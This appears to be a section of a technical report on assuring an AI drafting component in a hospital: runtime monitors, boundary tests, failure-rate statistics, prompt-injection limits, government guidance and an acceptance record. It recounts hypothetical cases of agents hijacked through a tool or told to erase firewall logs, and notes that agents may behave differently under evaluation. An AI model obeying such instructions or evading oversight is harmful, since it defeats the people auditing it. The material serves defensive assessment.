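Nesti and colleagues tested a rover with a learned controller and a monitor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The network was small enough to run without a hardware accelerator, so the experiment avoided the hardest timing problems.

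In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also kept a mobile robot safe while they injected faults. Their monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, almost 150 times as long. The longest decision still took less than a tenth of the control period, but a designer who had set aside time based on the average would have left far too little.

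A monitor that prevents every collision can still let a machine do the wrong job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that vehicle-level safety checks did not keep a journey correct when the high-level commands were faulty. A hospital delivery robot could avoid everyone in the corridor and still take a drug to the wrong ward. To prevent that, ordinary software would have to compare the robot's destination with the pharmacy's order before the robot sets off.

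## Testing the boundaries and deciding whether to accept the system

The hospital's chief information officer must approve or refuse the drafting component before it reads its first real message. The officer did not build the component, but the engineers can show their settings, test results and diagrams. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of protective measures, separates what a measure does from how much confidence anyone can have in it. A firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic is a strong measure, but until somebody tests it, the officer has only the engineers' word that it works.

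### What counts as evidence

| Kind of boundary | Evidence that it holds | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as the model enclave's firewall | The rules in force, and test connections that fail | The destination was switched off, so any connection would have failed |
| Permission, such as the limit on record lookups | The database's settings, and a forbidden lookup that it refuses | The model never attempted the lookup, so the database had nothing to refuse |
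| Secrecy of data, such as patients' notes | Marked dummy records that never appear outside | The text came out in different words and the search missed it |
| Order of steps, such as the fixed plan | A proof about the code around the model | The server runs a different version of the code |
| Hardware enclave | An attestation that the customer checks, and a failed check when testers alter the program | The approved program has a flaw |
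| Human review | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers know that a test is under way |

Inspecting the configuration takes the least work. The engineers should read each setting from the running system, because the file on disk may differ from what the program loaded. Even a correct setting may not work. Some vLLM versions, for example, ran a model's code even when this was disabled in the settings. The engineers should therefore also try to bypass every important setting.

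To check the firewall, testers log in to the model's virtual machine and try to connect to the internet, the records database and the log store. They then make the same connections from permitted machines to confirm that the destinations are working, and look in the firewall's log for the blocked attempts.

To test secrecy, the hospital already has a marked test record in each store. The testers add 20 invented patients, each taking a drug whose made-up name appears nowhere else. They use made-up names because a model can paraphrase a diagnosis more easily. The testers search for these names in other patients' prompts and drafts and in all outgoing traffic. They also deliberately put one of the names in another patient's draft to check that the search finds it.

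A proof can cover every case, which no set of tests can do. The hospital's fixed plan should satisfy this rule:

for every possible model output *o*, patients looked up(*o*) ⊆ {the sender}.

The engineers trace the patient number through the code to prove that it comes from the portal login and that the model's output cannot change it. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if an attacker controls all of the model's output. It does depend on the database and the token issuer working correctly, and on the server running the code the engineers read.

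To test those assumptions, the engineers replace the model with a small program that returns any output they specify. Suppose the plan has 12 topics, one of which leads to a list of 60 tests and another to the patient's five current medicines, while the other 10 have no further choices. That makes 10 + 60 + 5 = 75 permitted choices, so the engineers can try them all, along with hundreds of forbidden ones. The real model might never return a forbidden choice during testing, so a missing check could go unnoticed.

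No comparable evidence exists for the boundary between instructions and other text in the model's input, so the approver should reject any security claim that depends on that boundary.

### Why good results on ordinary messages are not enough

Suppose the component answers the hospital's 300 trial messages and no draft contains another patient's data. If each message has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

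(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

When a component passes every trial, 3 divided by the number of trials approximates the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence. If that limit is 1%, a service that receives 10,000 inputs of the tested kind a day could fail about 100 times a day, and the hospital, which receives 400, could fail four times a day. To show with the same confidence that the component fails at most once a year, or once in 146,000 messages, the hospital would need about 437,000 trials without a failure, which is about three years of messages.

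Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 300 messages were ten variations on each of 30 originals, and the variations on each original always succeeded or failed together, the hospital would effectively have only 30 trials and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

Attackers are outside the bound altogether. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of ordinary messages that are message *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that *x* causes a failure. The trial estimates an average,

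*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

while an attacker looks for the single message with the highest *f*(*x*). If one strange paragraph always works and no ordinary patient would ever write it, it adds nothing to *p*, and the attacker succeeds every time.

Testing with known attacks helps because one successful attack proves that a defence can fail, though stopping every attack in a test proves much less. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. By the same arithmetic, this suggests a failure rate below 0.5%, but only for an attacker who picks at random from those 629 attacks.

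A hostile message may also work only some of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, recommends generating several responses to the same prompt to reveal the full range of an agent's behaviour. If a message works one time in 50, a tester who sends it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have to send it about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

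The guidance adds that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that small changes of wording can affect the results of existing evaluations. Published results for defences need similar caution, since Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on live services at less than half the rate at which they evaluate attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* lists the NCSC's original reasons for caution, including the near impossibility of verifying a model across what could be billions of inputs.

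### What the official documents require

The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* apply to almost any system with a machine-learning component. The NCSC updated the 2022 version in May 2024, according to DataGuidance. The principles advise a formal security review before release and recommend that designers work out how a sudden rise in the model's error rate would affect the wider system. They also state that they are neither a full assurance framework nor a checklist. A specialist told Tech Monitor that the original version was "vague" on details, and the update still sets no threshold for accepting a system.

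The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter about permitted uses and limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Medical records are sensitive, so this would rule out the hospital's component if it is an agent. The guidance describes agents as systems that act autonomously and make long-term plans to meet loosely specified goals. The component arguably falls outside that description because its fixed plan gives the model no choice of steps. A model that chose which records to fetch would be much harder to defend.

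NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI through control overlays, sets of measures selected and adjusted for a particular kind of system. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 20 October the project's page had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026.

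In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue two drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. The outline covers predictive AI, and one of its two examples is maintenance forecasts, so it suits the generator model better than the hospital's drafting component. NIST also assumes a breach would have only a moderate impact, so a hospital where a wrong dose could kill someone may have to start from stricter controls.

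| | NCSC's principles | Joint guidance | NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published | Published | Early draft for discussion |
| Before use | Formal security review | Adversarial testing, then deployment in phases | Tests for data leaks, and quality targets |
| After a change | Treat a retrained model as a new one | Evaluate continuously, and reduce access after failures | Analyse the impact, and scan again if the change is significant |
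| What the assessor must decide | Which principles apply, and how much risk is acceptable | What counts as low-risk | The targets, and how often to test |

All three documents treat AI as part of an organisation's ordinary security work. They recommend threat modelling, monitoring and a fresh assessment after changes. None specifies an acceptable failure rate or a sufficient number of tests. Words such as "significant" and "appropriate" also leave much of the decision to the assessor.

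The joint guidance mixes measures that don't depend on a model behaving well with ones that do, such as having a second agent check the first. The approver has to tell them apart. The NCSC states that limiting what users can type cannot eliminate prompt injection.

NIST comes closest to asking for the evidence described above. Its outline lists, among possible additions, penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and "formal correspondence", a proof that a design matches its security policy. But NIST lets organisations adopt only the overlays' suggestions that apply to them, so a supplier who claims to follow the overlays has to say which measures it adopted. The overlays match measures to a 2025 list of attacks. These matches may change, because NIST (2026) issued a draft successor on 9 November that concentrates on agents.

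Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none addresses, from the customer's side, whether a provider runs the model it sold. The small clinic that rents its model therefore has to get that assurance from attestation or its contract.

### Changes that reopen the decision

An approval applies to one version of the system in one place, with one set of permissions. The hospital decides in advance what each kind of change will require.

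| Change | What it could undo | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a 4-bit version of the same model | The quality of drafts | File checks, the quality trial and the planted errors |
| New standing instructions or text template | The same | The same |
| New serving software or driver | The isolation of the model server | Inspection of settings and blocked connections |
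| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | The proof about lookups | The proof and the tests with a stand-in model |
| New data source | The list of people who can put text in a prompt | The flow diagram and the dummy records |
| New host | Nearly everything | The whole assessment |
| New user of the component's output | The clinician's review | The flow diagram and permissions |

The proof about lookups holds for any model output, so new weights do not affect it. This saves the hospital much work, since it will probably change models more often than it changes the fixed plan. Instructions get the same treatment as weights because a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, as the outline warns for predictive systems.

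The last row covers a change that people may not think to report. In a hypothetical case from the joint guidance, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

The NCSC treats a model as still learning whenever data collected during operation affects its behaviour. Read literally, this covers the hospital's component even though its weights never change, because a reply filed today can influence a draft next month. The hospital cannot reassess the system after every new note, so it approves each source of data and the labels on it, and reopens the decision if either changes.

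### Monitoring and rollback

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The hospital can still prove properties of its five-step program, because it is ordinary code, but it can only observe the quality of the model's writing.

The NCSC warns against relying on a model to detect a rise in its own errors. The hospital's quality team therefore plants 60 errors a month in drafts for invented patients and counts how many the clinicians catch. The dummy records stay in place so the search for their names can run every night.

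Monitoring also depends on intact logs. In another hypothetical case from the guidance, an agent that installs updates has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The hospital therefore lets the drafting software add entries to the log store but not change or delete them.

The simplest rollback is to switch the component off, after which nurses answer messages without drafts. Going back to an earlier version takes more care, because old serving software may contain a flaw that the update fixed. The hospital therefore restores only the previous weights and runs them on the current software, a combination it has already tested.

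Neither kind of rollback undoes what a faulty version has already written. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the component may have drafted 1,200 replies. Staff can find them because the event log records which model version drafted each reply, but checking them at two minutes each would take 40 hours. Before approval, the hospital practises both finding these replies and switching the component off.

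### Grounds for refusing the component

The approver should refuse a component if only the model's good behaviour prevents a serious harm, however well the model did in trials. Missing evidence is also a reason to refuse. A supplier may have good grounds for not showing its configuration, but the approver then cannot tell whether the boundary is sound. The hospital should also refuse if it has nobody to read the alarms or no way to work without the component.

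A component can pass every security test and still not be worth having. The approver needs to know how often serious errors occur without it. Suppose an audit of 8,000 replies that nurses wrote unaided finds 12 serious errors, which at 400 replies a day is about three every five days. If the component and its reviewers together let through more than that, they save time but put patients at greater risk. The joint guidance also suggests asking whether the organisation could reduce or eliminate the repetitive task instead. The hospital might find that many patients ask for the same information, which it could put on the portal.

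The approver can refuse the system temporarily or only in part. For example, they can withhold one permission, such as repeat prescriptions, or allow a trial at a single clinic.

### The hospital's acceptance record

The system is the drafting component with its fixed plan, running on the hospital's own model server. The record identifies the weights and program code by their hashes.

**First assessment, 2 February:**

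| Boundary | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portal to clinical zone | Test messages with invisible characters arrived as plain text, marked untrusted | Pass |
| Record lookup | Proof checked by a second engineer; stand-in model tried all 75 permitted choices and 500 forbidden ones; database refused every lookup of a second patient | Pass |
| Record contents to prompts and drafts | No name from the 20 dummy records appeared under another patient; the search found the name planted as a control | Pass |
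| Model server to other machines | Rules inspected; all forbidden test connections failed and appeared in the firewall's log | Pass |
| Supplier to hospital | Server refused a weights file with one altered byte | Pass |
| Drafting software to log store | Store refused to change or delete an entry | Pass |
| Draft to clinician | Clinicians caught 54 of 60 planted errors | Pass, with the risk below |
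| Sent reply into the medical record | A tester changed one word of a draft before sending it; the clinical application filed the reply as an ordinary clinician's note, and the next draft quoted it as trusted | **Fail** |

**Decision on 2 February:** refused. The failed boundary would let a patient's false statement, or the model's own mistake, return as a clinician's opinion.

To fix this, when the component looks up a record for a message, the records database now labels every reply to that message. The database no longer relies on the clinical application to pass the label on, and no ward account can remove the label.

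In the second assessment, on 16 February, the label remained in all 40 edited replies. The engineers had changed the database, so they also repeated the lookup tests, which passed.

**Risks accepted:**

- Clinicians caught 90% of the planted errors, but with only 60 errors the true share could be as low as 80%. If one draft in 200 contains a serious error, up to two would get through every five days, compared with about three in replies that nurses write unaided.
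- Text loses its label if a clinician copies it by hand into a new note. A weekly search compares new notes with recent drafts.

The system was approved on 16 February for one clinic with about 40 messages a day, and for the whole hospital from 2 March if no boundary fails. Repeat prescriptions remain switched off.

Drafting should be suspended if a dummy name appears outside its own record, the model server makes an outgoing connection, or clinicians catch fewer than 48 of the 60 errors planted in a month.

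**Reassess:** after any change in the hospital's table, and by 16 February next year even if nothing has changed.
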